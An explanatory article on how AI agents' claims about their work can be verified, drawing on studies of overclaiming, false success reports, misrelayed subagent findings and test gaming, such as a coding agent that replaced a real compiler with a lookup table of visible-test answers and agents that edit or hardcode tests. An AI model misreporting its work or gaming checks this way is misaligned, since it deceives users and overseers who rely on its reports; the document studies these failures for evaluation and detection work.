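# Verification status of AI agent outputs: who checked a result, how, and when

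## What does it mean to say that an agent's output has been verified?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps, each of which depends on what the last one returned. It can open files, run programs, query databases and send messages. People use agents to write and repair software, compute figures from data, answer customers and draft research reports. At the end of a run, the agent usually delivers its output, such as changed code, a table or a draft, along with a work report, which is its own account of what it did and found. These reports often include a line such as "I tested this" or "all figures checked".

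A line like that is a claim about checking. A verification status is more definite. It gives the outcome of checking one claim, who or what checked it, the method and evidence used, which version was checked, and when.

An agent's work report can be checked against the transcript, which records the run's tool calls, tool results and messages, or against the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends a run by announcing a successful booking, though success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The transcript can show whether the agent sent a booking request and what came back, but confirming the reservation requires checking the database. Work reports do not reliably match even the transcript. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos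 and colleagues (2026) often found agents claiming to have read files that they never opened.

A claim is a single checkable statement in an output or a work report. A checker is the person, program or model that tests a claim against evidence. A relying party is the person or system that acts on the result, such as the engineer who decides to release the code. The last term comes from computer security, where machines have long had to give other machines evidence that they are in good order. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe an "attester" that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence under a policy, and a relying party that applies its own policy to the verifier's result. An agent with its transcript corresponds fairly well to the attester,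 and a checker to the verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues also separate trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. A verification status can inform that choice, but whoever relies on the output still has to make it, because the same "verified" label may be enough for a prototype and far too little for a payment system.

They also allow one entity to hold several roles at once. An agent that runs its own tests and reports the results is both attester and verifier. That is fine in itself, but the relying party needs to know it. How the result reaches the relying party also matters. In their passport model, the attester collects the verifier's result and presents it to others, as a traveller presents a passport. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier and gets the result directly.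 An agent that copies "the test service passed this" into its work report is following the passport model, but the result is unauthenticated unless somebody has signed it.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes one definition from the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015: confirmation, through objective evidence, that something fulfils its specified requirements. NIST's *validation* entry has nearly the same wording, except that the requirements are those of "a specific intended use or application". The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work, summarizes the difference in its entries *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*: verification concerns whether the builders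 built the system right, and validation concerns whether they built the right system.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to change its software so that no refund exceeds the price of the returned item. The agent does this, and a checker confirms it. If the shop also owes customers their delivery charge when goods arrive broken, the new code has been verified against the stated requirement but is not valid, because it won't refund everything the shop owes.

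An output can also fail its check and still meet the user's need. Anthropic's guide describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a problem from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model failed the test as written, although in Anthropic's view it had found the user a better solution. The airline might disagree, since validation always depends on whose need is being considered. The guide also describes a task from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. The task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for the file in one particular place, so an agent can follow every instruction and still fail.

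An output can't be verified until someone has written down what it must satisfy. This is often easy enough for code. It is harder for a research report because experts may disagree about whether a survey is comprehensive, as Anthropic points out, and the material the report rests on keeps changing. A reviewer can still check narrower claims than "this report is good", such as whether the retrieved sources support each statement or whether the report covers a list of facts that any good answer must include.

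The objective evidence can come from activities other than testing. NIST's *Verification*, an entry in a forensic-science lexicon, gives examples that include doing the calculation a second way and comparing a new design with a similar proven one. The entry uses "verified" for the corresponding status, so the word implies that a confirming activity took place, and a reader may reasonably ask which one.

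### The fields of a status

An adequate verification status has seven fields: the exact claim, the outcome, the checker, the method, the evidence, the version checked and the time. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for attaching checkable records to agents' outputs, has a similar list: claim, source, procedure, verifier identity, timestamp and outcome. Kadaboina wants all of them recorded so that an auditor can repeat the check later without the agent's help. He contrasts such a record with a mere verdict. If five language models vote that an answer looks right, the vote is only a judgment about the answer, and adding more voters still gives an auditor nothing to re-run.

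Kadaboina's records have no separate field for the version. He ties each record to its source with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. For agents' work, the version of the output itself should have its own field, because an agent can run the tests, see them pass and then keep editing.

In an invented example, an online shop's software refunds the whole order when a customer returns one item out of three. An agent works on the bug and writes, "Refund bug fixed, all tests pass." Later, a separate test service that the agent cannot alter fetches a named version of the code and runs the shop's tests on it.

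| Field | The agent's sentence alone | The test service's run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Loose: which tests, and which refunds? | All 212 tests in the refund suite pass, including a new one for returning one item out of three |
| Outcome | Success, asserted | Verified |
| Checker | Blank | The shop's test service |
| Method | Blank | Full run of the suite on a clean copy of the code |
| Evidence | Blank | Stored log: 212 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped |
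| Version checked | Blank | Commit 4e1c9a7 (a commit is a saved state of the code) |
| Time | Blank | 6 October 2026, 14:12 UTC |

The bare sentence leaves five of the seven fields blank and only half fills the claim. It may still be true, but it fits several quite different histories. The agent may have run all 212 tests on the final code, or run the three tests nearest the fault and then made two more edits, or run nothing. A relying party with access to the transcript could fill some of the blanks by finding the test command and its result and checking for later edits.

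The right-hand column is better, but its claims are narrower than one might expect, and "Refund bug fixed" is not among them. The run covers one instance of the fault, a return of one item out of three, and doesn't show what happens when the order had a discount code. The table also doesn't show who wrote the new test. If the agent did, it set part of the requirement that the service then confirmed was met.

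Agent testers commonly break a broad statement into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Anthropic gives an example in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. One check searches the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another searches the transcript for an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message. A language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. "The agent handled the refund well" thus becomes several claims, and someone relying on the result might readily accept the database check but be more cautious about the judgment on empathy.

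The method field matters because "verified" can describe checks of very different strength. In Kadaboina's format, an agent can claim that a case resembles an earlier one and record a similarity score, which the checker then recomputes. If the agent records no score, the format returns "verified" as long as the similarity program produces any number. Kadaboina acknowledges this and advises regulated users to reject such results, but a reader who saw only the outcome could not tell how closely the cases matched.

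A verification status also applies to a single output, not to the agent in general, because agents' behaviour varies from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Verifying one refund fix is therefore only weak evidence that the agent's next one will be correct.

### Four outcomes, and the checker's own breakdowns

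The outcome field looks as if it needs two values, pass and fail. Krausz (2026), in *The verification.* Constraint Family*, argues for four. His text is an Internet-Draft dated 1 October 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF, and this one is an individual submission with no formal standing, due to expire in April 2027. It is one person's proposal (he credits several others for reviews and corrections), not a standard. The vocabulary is useful all the same. With the refund example added, the outcomes are:

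- Verified: the checker tested the claim against evidence, and the evidence supports it. All 212 tests pass.
- Contradicted: the checker tested the claim, and the evidence is inconsistent with it. Returning one item still pays back the whole order.
- Indeterminate: the check ran and did not settle the matter. Krausz asks for a reason here. "Divergence" means that signals disagree and the checker cannot tell which side is at fault, as when two runs of the same version give different results. "Absence" means that the check produced no signal, as when the test command finishes without finding any tests to run.
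- Not evaluated: nobody performed a check.

A pass-or-fail display has to show the last two as either passes or failures, and both choices are misleading. It is more dangerous to count an empty test run as a pass because nothing failed.

Krausz also requires the checker to mark a result "instrument failure" when a check can't finish because the checker's own equipment broke, for example because it timed out, a program it depends on crashed, or it fed itself malformed data. This applies whichever of the four outcomes the result carries, and the checker may not present the result as a finding about the claim. Suppose the test service cannot start its database and all 212 tests end in errors. Someone who takes this for a contradiction will look for a fault in the refund code, and an agent told to make the tests pass may start rewriting correct code. Marking the result "not evaluated, instrument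 failure" directs attention to the test service instead.

Krausz supports the rule with a case from outside software testing. Over the same nineteen days, two parties sent requests to the same address on one web server. One sent requests at a high rate and counted 3,008 replies with status code 429 ("too many requests"). The other sent one request a day and received no 429 replies. The first party's request rate caused the refusals, so it would have been wrong to report them as server failures, even though the count was accurate. Krausz therefore asks anyone who publishes a count of negative results to first list the status codes behind it, and to state what they observed and from where.

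Not every scheme distinguishes these cases. Kadaboina's scheme has three outcomes (verified, rejected and unverifiable), and his extension for agent networks automatically marks a claim unverifiable if the check misses its deadline. The same label then covers both a late check and a claim that no available source can settle. Birkholz and colleagues, by contrast, list an unreachable verifier and evidence that does not pass as separate ways for the process to fail.

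In Krausz's decision table, an agent may act only on a "verified" result whose confidence reaches a set threshold and which has also withstood adversarial probing, meaning deliberate attempts to break it. All other actions are halted, so two values would be enough to decide whether the agent may act. But whoever deals with a halted action needs the finer labels to know whether to fix the code, find better evidence, run the check, or repair the checker. The labels also make it possible to exclude the checker's breakdowns from measured failure rates, which would otherwise be wrong by an unknown amount.

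There is still little evidence that checkers can apply the vocabulary correctly. One developer published five test cases for his own checker and reported that it passed them all on 28 September 2026. The instrument-failure case used a deliberately triggered error, so it does not show that the checker catches every internal fault, and Krausz says he has not run the cases himself. Krausz's format makes the method label and the list of evidence optional, so a relying party can get a receipt that conforms to the draft but lacks two of the seven fields.

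### How much a pass is worth

Checkers make mistakes even when nothing breaks. Krausz reports a score of 57.6% for a reference implementation on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims for checking against web evidence. A single score of that sort does not tell a relying party how often a "verified" is wrong. For that one needs three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct before any check, $t$ the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Bayes' rule then gives

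$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are correct and pass. The denominator is the share that pass, rightly or wrongly.

Take 1,000 outputs with $p = 0.7$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.4$ (made-up values, chosen for illustration). Of the 700 correct outputs, 665 pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 120 pass. That makes 785 passes, of which 665 are deserved, so an output that passed is correct with probability of about 0.85. The check has helped, since the figure was 0.7 before, but roughly one pass in seven is still wrong. Changing only $f$ gives:

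| False acceptance rate $f$ | Wrong outputs passed, of 300 | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 120 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 285 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, the checker passes wrong outputs exactly as often as correct ones, so a pass doesn't change the probability that the output is correct. An agent that adds "all tests pass" to 95% of its correct work and 95% of its wrong work is a checker of this kind. Its claim is often true, but it doesn't help a reader tell correct work from wrong work.

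Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is correct, $p/(1-p)$, by $t/f$. With $t = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19 for the strictest checker in the table, about 2.4 for the middle one and 1 for the last. A relying party therefore learns little from the rate at which a checker passes good work, $t$, without also knowing the rate at which it passes bad work, $f$, which people who announce a successful check tend to leave out.

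The starting share $p$ matters too. On harder tasks, where only 30% of outputs are correct, a pass from the middle checker raises the probability that an output is correct from 0.30 to about 0.50. The value of $f$ can also vary for the same checker, depending on the kinds of wrong output it checks. A test suite that reliably catches crashes may pass nearly every refund that is off by a few cents.

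"Correct" in the formula can mean that an output meets the written requirement or that it meets the need, and the result depends on which meaning is used. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 outputs meet the written requirement, but only 600 of those also do what the shop needed. The strictest checker in the table passes 680 outputs, about 98% of which meet the requirement. If it passes the 600 at the same rate as the other 100, then 570 of the 680 meet the need, or about 84%. That is about the same percentage as the mediocre checker achieves when the requirement matches the need.

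## Can an agent's own report of its checks be believed?

An agent that ends a run with "all done, tests pass" acts as its own checker, and its false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs in which it still reports success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured something very close to this rate in 9,876 published runs of eight model families on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where a program compares the final database with the one the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent still announced a completed action in its closing message, such as a $686 refund that the database did not contain. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". Another 21% of the failures matched both kinds of phrase or neither, so the real figure could be higher.

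The agents succeeded in the other 8,146 runs. Even if they announced every success, about 7% of their announcements (616 of 8,762) would be false. An announcement therefore raises the probability that the task is done from 82% to at most 93%. The rate of false claims varied widely between agents. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that in these runs it used the reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

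The rate also depended on the setting. Agents falsely announced success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. An agent may be less likely to make a false claim when someone else can check it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks, and it produced 15 false successes.

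Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status gave no information about the outcome, and Advani excluded them. In the other two designs, agents reported "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status (75.8%). These runs used models of the GPT-4o generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

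### OverclaimBench

Advani compares the agent's claim with the outcome of the task. A work report also contains claims about the work itself, such as which files the agent read, and these can be false even when the outcome is good. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test such claims. It has five review tasks, each ending in a one-page brief: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a vetting of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work (519 documents). The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review and don't pressure it, and all its tools work. The files for any one task fit together in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so if one of those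 models leaves a file unopened, lack of room isn't the reason.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which leaves 1,140 runs.

A program then searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one file. If a single such line appeared in a tool result, the file counted as opened. This rule is very lenient, because an agent could see one line of a 200-line file and get credit for opening it. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

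For runs that left files unopened, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final reply, its saved report and the list of files it had and had not opened. The judge labeled a run an "explicit overclaim" if the agent falsely claimed a full review, an "omission" if it didn't mention the gap, and an "admission" if it disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as misleading.

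Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In their reports on those runs, they explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in 19.6%. The first two groups were misleading and together made up 80.4% of the reports. By model, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

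The ranking of the models depends on whether silence counts as misleading, which is open to argument. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but said nothing about the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about the gap. It admitted the gap in 25 incomplete runs and falsely claimed to have read everything in the other 36. Because the prompt asked for the scope of the review, it seems fair to hold silence against the agent.

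Some reports contain blatantly false claims. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports are misleading without stating anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and it never saw the contents of 85 of them. A reader would probably think the agent had examined all 221. Honest reports are possible on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 once stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

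Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in the files for each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to find each one. This shows which defects can go unnoticed when an agent falsely claims to have checked the files.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened, did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
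| Left files unopened, claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that claimed a full review but had left files unread missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. These rates are shares of defects, not of runs, and they pool tasks of unequal difficulty, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of unread files. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the largest share of defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects are hard to spot. Someone who reads such an admission at least knows that the review is incomplete.

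Agents reported only 83.2% of defects even when they had fully seen the evidence. In the proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective file and asked for a sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the model recognized a familiar argument and took that for checking. An agent's claim that it "checked line by line" can therefore be false even when it was given every line.

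The evidence has several weak points. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that they used few tasks and designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also made the tasks demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behavior, so the rates describe long, tedious reviews and not agents' work in general. The judge model gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but it could be consistently wrong, and Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. They keep the files and code private so that future models cannot train on them, and others need approved access to replicate the exact results.

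### Claims passed on from subagents

Many agents can start subagents, which do part of the task and report back. The main agent then bases part of its own report on theirs. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues tested whether using subagents helps, with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five tasks. They required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and forbade delegation in the other half.

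| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file unopened, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews and made a user less likely to receive a misleading report. Multiplying the last two rows gives about 276 misleading reports out of 600 without delegation and 183 with it. The last row covers only the reviews that left a gap, which were fewer with delegation. When a delegated review left a gap, the report almost never disclosed it. The increase in undisclosed gaps as a share of all gaps was statistically clear for the Claude models, while the GPT models were already close to 100% without delegation.

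One plausible cause is that the main agent doesn't know what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, that it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A tentative claim can also become a stated fact as it passes from one agent to the next. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session about silent audio playback in which a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio, though nothing in the session had isolated it as the cause.

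A careful report separates what the agent checked itself from what a subagent checked. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 listed which parts of the infrastructure code it had read directly and which parts a subagent had swept. It said it had also checked the subagent's major findings itself, including the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm. The checker field of a verification status then has two entries, the agent and the subagent, and the reader can see who checked each finding.

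### Reports in real development work

Unlike OverclaimBench, which uses invented tasks, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with coding agents. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find episodes where the developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation did not support. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed that it hadn't.

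That percentage is a share of complaints, not a rate of false reports per session. It also excludes false reports that developers did not notice or fixed without complaining. Tang and colleagues found that the share of self-reporting problems rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment episodes per user turn fell. The rise was not significant within code editors or command-line tools alone, so part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where such complaints were more common (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors).

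Yang and colleagues started from the self-reporting episodes in this collection and kept those in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims by comparing each with the session's records. Some claims fall into more than one category:

- Overstated task success, 235 claims (69.3%). An agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program and told the user it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
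- Misreported observations, 45 claims (13.3%). An agent filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to one line, which showed only that the tool had run, and reported "All clean."
- Faulty technical explanations, 42 claims (12.4%), such as the audio diagnosis above.
- Misattributed evidence, 28 claims (8.3%). An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version. Numbers attached to the wrong experiment are errors of the same kind.

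Most of these agents had edited files, run checks and pushed code, but then claimed more than the checks could support. Such overstated claims are hard to catch because a reader who looks for signs of work will find them. The plugin test, for example, did pass, but it had not exercised the services that the real startup depended on.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). A few long cases raised the averages well above the medians. Yang and colleagues also labeled 40.28% of the users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. They note that the failing software may itself have caused part of that dissatisfaction.

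Because cases that begin with a complaint cannot show how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of logged sessions, and took at most one work report from each. Of the resulting 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established, so some of these claims may be true. Yang and colleagues do not offer the figure as an estimate for the whole collection, partly because reports from long and short sessions were not equally likely to be selected and partly because they could not settle every claim.

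### Why the rates differ

The headline figures from these studies answer different questions.

| Study | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | 774 runs that left a file unopened | A false claim of full review, or silence about the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | 435 sampled work reports | At least one claim that the records contradict or do not support |
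| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | The agent misreported the status of its work |
| Advani | 36% | 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench | A closing message that announces success |

The OverclaimBench figure is not comparable to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, even when it is recalculated as a share of all runs. On that basis, 622 of 1,140 runs (54.6%) ended in misleading reports. Explicit overclaims alone make up 35.9%, which is close to 37.24% only by coincidence. OverclaimBench tests only claims about which files the agent read, in tasks chosen because they bring out misleading reports. Yang and colleagues test every claim about the work, in whatever tasks developers brought, some of them a few minutes long, and they do not count omissions. The models also differ, since the SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, before several of the models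 in OverclaimBench were released.

Although the studies used different agents, tasks and definitions, they all found false reports often enough that a relying party cannot accept an agent's unsupported statement of success in place of a check.

### Comparing a report with its transcript

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program based on the model GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims automatically. It receives the complete work report and the part of the transcript that precedes it, but nothing later, such as the user's complaint. It splits the report into checkable claims. For each claim, it looks for the relevant records and runs checks drawn from the four categories: whether the record shows the number or action, whether the evidence belongs to the version described, whether the work covers everything claimed, and whether anything establishes the stated cause. It returns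 a judgment of faithful or unfaithful, with supporting passages and reasons.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch. A baseline that used the same model, but was only asked to find any unfaithful claims, missed it.

Yang and colleagues scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports and give FaithDetector a macro-F1 of 93.06%. Its meaning takes a few steps. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

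$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For unfaithful claims, precision was 90.93% and recall was 86.98%, so F1 was 88.91%. F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, which gives the rarer class equal weight. This matters because, judging from the published figures, only about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. A program that labeled every claim faithful would be right about nearly 80% of them, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

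The false acceptance rate is more useful to a relying party. FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims and the baseline missed 40%, while both passed nearly all faithful ones. So when FaithDetector doesn't flag a claim, the odds that the claim is faithful are multiplied by about 7.5, compared with about 2.4 for the baseline.

Those multipliers apply to agreement with the transcript, not to the correctness of the work, and they come from one dataset, SWE-chat. FaithDetector's categories also come from SWE-chat, although Yang and colleagues kept the development sessions out of the test. One author labeled the claims and another verified the labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. They also excluded claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute, which a reader of a real report cannot do.

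Judge models did much worse at catching false successes in Advani's tests. Advani measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5. Five judge models with various prompts never exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's alarms were false. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

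FaithDetector probably succeeded where these judges failed partly because of its procedure. It checks each claim against the records, while the judges gave one verdict on a whole run. It also uses a much newer model, which makes the cause hard to isolate, but the baseline used the same model and still missed 40% of the unfaithful claims.

### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks and reinforcing the behavior that scores well. If the grader reads a convincing summary and cannot see whether the work was done, a false claim of completion scores as well as a true one, and may score better than an honest report of partial work. A false claim also saves more work on longer tasks, since it takes only a few words however long the task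 is.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could come to report work it hasn't finished. In specification gaming, training rewarded unfinished work that came with a confident report, so the model learned to produce it. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, so the rewards never separated finishing from claiming to finish. The difference would show up only later, on tedious tasks. Better graders would address specification gaming directly, but preventing misgeneralization would also require training tasks hard enough that the agent might stop early.

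Most of the evidence is indirect. The most specific is OpenAI's explanation, reported by Smyth and colleagues, that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. Yang and colleagues mention a simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model but not its accuracy. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that much the same explanation applies to their own data. The explanation is also consistent with agents writing solutions that pass the tests without doing the task.

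One of Advani's results fits this explanation less well. If agents overclaim because hard tasks take more work, false claims should be more common on harder tasks. But among the failed AppWorld runs, the share with a false "success" report fell from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. This suggests that some false reports are ordinary mistakes about whether the work succeeded, which a change in rewards for honesty might not remove. It does not refute the explanation, since the models are old and an agent that fails an easy task may not have noticed the failure.

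According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has tried to reduce misleading reports by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that, and they claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6%. These rates don't show that the training failed, because nobody has published results for the same models without it. The OverclaimBench tasks are also long but feasible, and a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

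Developers now measure the problem themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model's honesty is much improved, especially in agentic work. OverclaimBench did not test Opus 4.8, but on that benchmark Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs.

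Settling the cause would require training otherwise identical models, some under graders that can see the transcript and some under graders that cannot, and then comparing their reports. Nobody has yet done this. Yang and colleagues propose a related test for the graders, which would hold the work fixed and vary only the report, from overstated to accurate to so hedged that it hides real progress. A good grader should give all three the same credit for the task and prefer the accurate report. They also warn against using a detector like theirs as the source of reward, because agents might learn to write the claims it fails to catch.

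## What does a passing test or a machine-checked proof establish?

Anyone who can't rely on an agent's report about its code can run tests instead. To test a program, somebody chooses an input, works out what the program should return for it, and runs the program. The test passes if the output matches the expected result.

Suppose the online shop refunds the price of returned goods but keeps a 5-dollar fee when the goods cost less than 50 dollars. An agent writes this function:

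```
def refund(price):
    if price >= 50:
        return price
    return price - 5
```

The first test uses an 80-dollar return. Under the shop's rule the refund should be 80, the function returns 80, and the test passes. The second test uses a 20-dollar return, expects 15, and also passes. Together the tests run every line of the function, but they directly establish only that this version gives the right refund for those two prices. For any other price, a reader has to assume that the function treats similar inputs alike. That assumption is usually fair within a range such as 60 to 100 dollars, weaker near the 50-dollar limit, and worthless if the program was written to recognize the test inputs.

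### How a pass can mislead

The simplest problem is a missing case. If a customer returns a 3-dollar item, the function gives −2, so the shop charges the customer 2 dollars. Both tests pass because neither uses a price below 5 dollars.

The expected result in a test can also be wrong. If the person who wrote the tests misread the rule as "more than 50 dollars", the test for a 50-dollar return will expect 45. A correct function will then fail the test, and a function with the same mistake will pass.

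When the agent writes the tests, the same misreading of the task can end up in both the code and the tests, and a pass shows only that the two agree. The agent can also take its expected results from the program's own output. For example, it might run the function on 3, get −2 and record −2 as the right answer. It can also delete, skip or edit an existing test that fails. A checker can catch these changes by comparing the test files with the versions from before the run, or avoid the problem by running the original tests on the new code. Neither step helps when only the agent has written tests for a new feature.

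Finally, the agent can fit its solution to the tests it sees. A refund function that returned 80 for an input of 80, 15 for an input of 20 and nothing for any other input would pass both tests above. A coding agent did something very similar when asked to write a compiler.

### Held-out tests

Held-out tests are tests that the agent could not see while it worked. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used them to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of agents' programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database program, the visible tests separately check joining tables,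 grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues then compute

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

The most extreme result came from the compiler task, which requires writing a program that translates C code into a form the machine can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around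 the agent kept whichever candidate scored higher on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

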